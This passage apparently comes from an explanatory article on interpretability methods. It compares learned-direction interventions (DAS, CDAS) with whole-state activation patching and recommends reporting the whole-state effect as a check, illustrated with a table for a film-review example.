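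In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found reliance on such activity in at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions. This partly supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is. However, the same check detected at most 2.6 per cent of successes through the fourth kind of planted pathway, which keeps every neuron within its normal range. It also does not cover pathways through attention, where Tanyel and Ayvaz located much of the excess, so their findings are compatible with Liu and Chen's.

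In 2026, Yuntai Bao and colleagues proposed another remedy, a version of DAS called CDAS, which trains the swap to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of making one answer as probable as possible. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, CDAS brought the median effect at the last state to between 0.91 and 1.06 times the effect of patching the whole state. CDAS helped much less inside the network. At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with a swap elsewhere in the layer. Cross-entropy DAS moved the output towards the source's answer at 4,300 of these sites, and CDAS did so at 3,720. Most of these effects were small, but a swap shouldn't be trained to match the source run's output at a site that contributes nothing to that output.

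### When the causal model supplies the labels

In these experiments, the target SCM supplies both the labels used to train the direction and the answers used to score it, so agreement with the SCM is partly a product of the method. An SCM for subject–verb agreement implies that the answer should change to "are", but not by how much. That is left to the cross-entropy loss, which always rewards a larger change.

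As with reversible maps, testing on new examples does not remove this influence, because a direction can push the output too far on every sentence, including new ones. On IOI with two names, DAS still exceeded the whole-state effect in all 13 models tested on new sentence templates.

Rotations could not make the copy model fit a network trained on the equality task, so the labels alone do not determine the score. A high score does show that researchers can make the network give the SCM's answers by intervening on a direction in it. To conclude that the network itself follows the SCM at that site, they need evidence that training the direction could not have produced. Suppose the SCM for the film review has sentiment pass through the word "cherished" at layer 10. The learned direction's 86 per cent would look like strong confirmation, but whole-state patching supports only a small contribution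 from that site.

### Reporting the whole-state effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with its uncertainty. Since some sites matter only in combination, also measure what the site adds when one other region of the same layer is swapped with it, and use the larger figure.
2. Divide the learned effect by this figure. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
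3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. Once the other region has been chosen, the procedure needs at most five runs of the network per test pair for each site. The table shows each effect for the film review as a multiple of the effect of replacing the entire input.

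| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Learned, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The check can miss an effect that the network produces only through three or more regions together, which would make a genuine contribution look like an excess. It also measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot show whether the direction is the right one. In the network that copies x, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is one and the check does not flag it. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated by other means has a ratio of about 1.14.

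A more serious restriction is that whole-state patching is a fair reference only for inputs where the SCM's answer after the swap is the source's own answer, as in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. It is not a fair reference when the SCM requires one variable to change and others to stay the same, as in *MIB*'s tests of the carry and of facts about cities. In those tests, a good method should do better than copying the whole state. If h2 in the two-coordinate example held a variable that should stay fixed, +3 would be the correct effect and +1 the wrong one.
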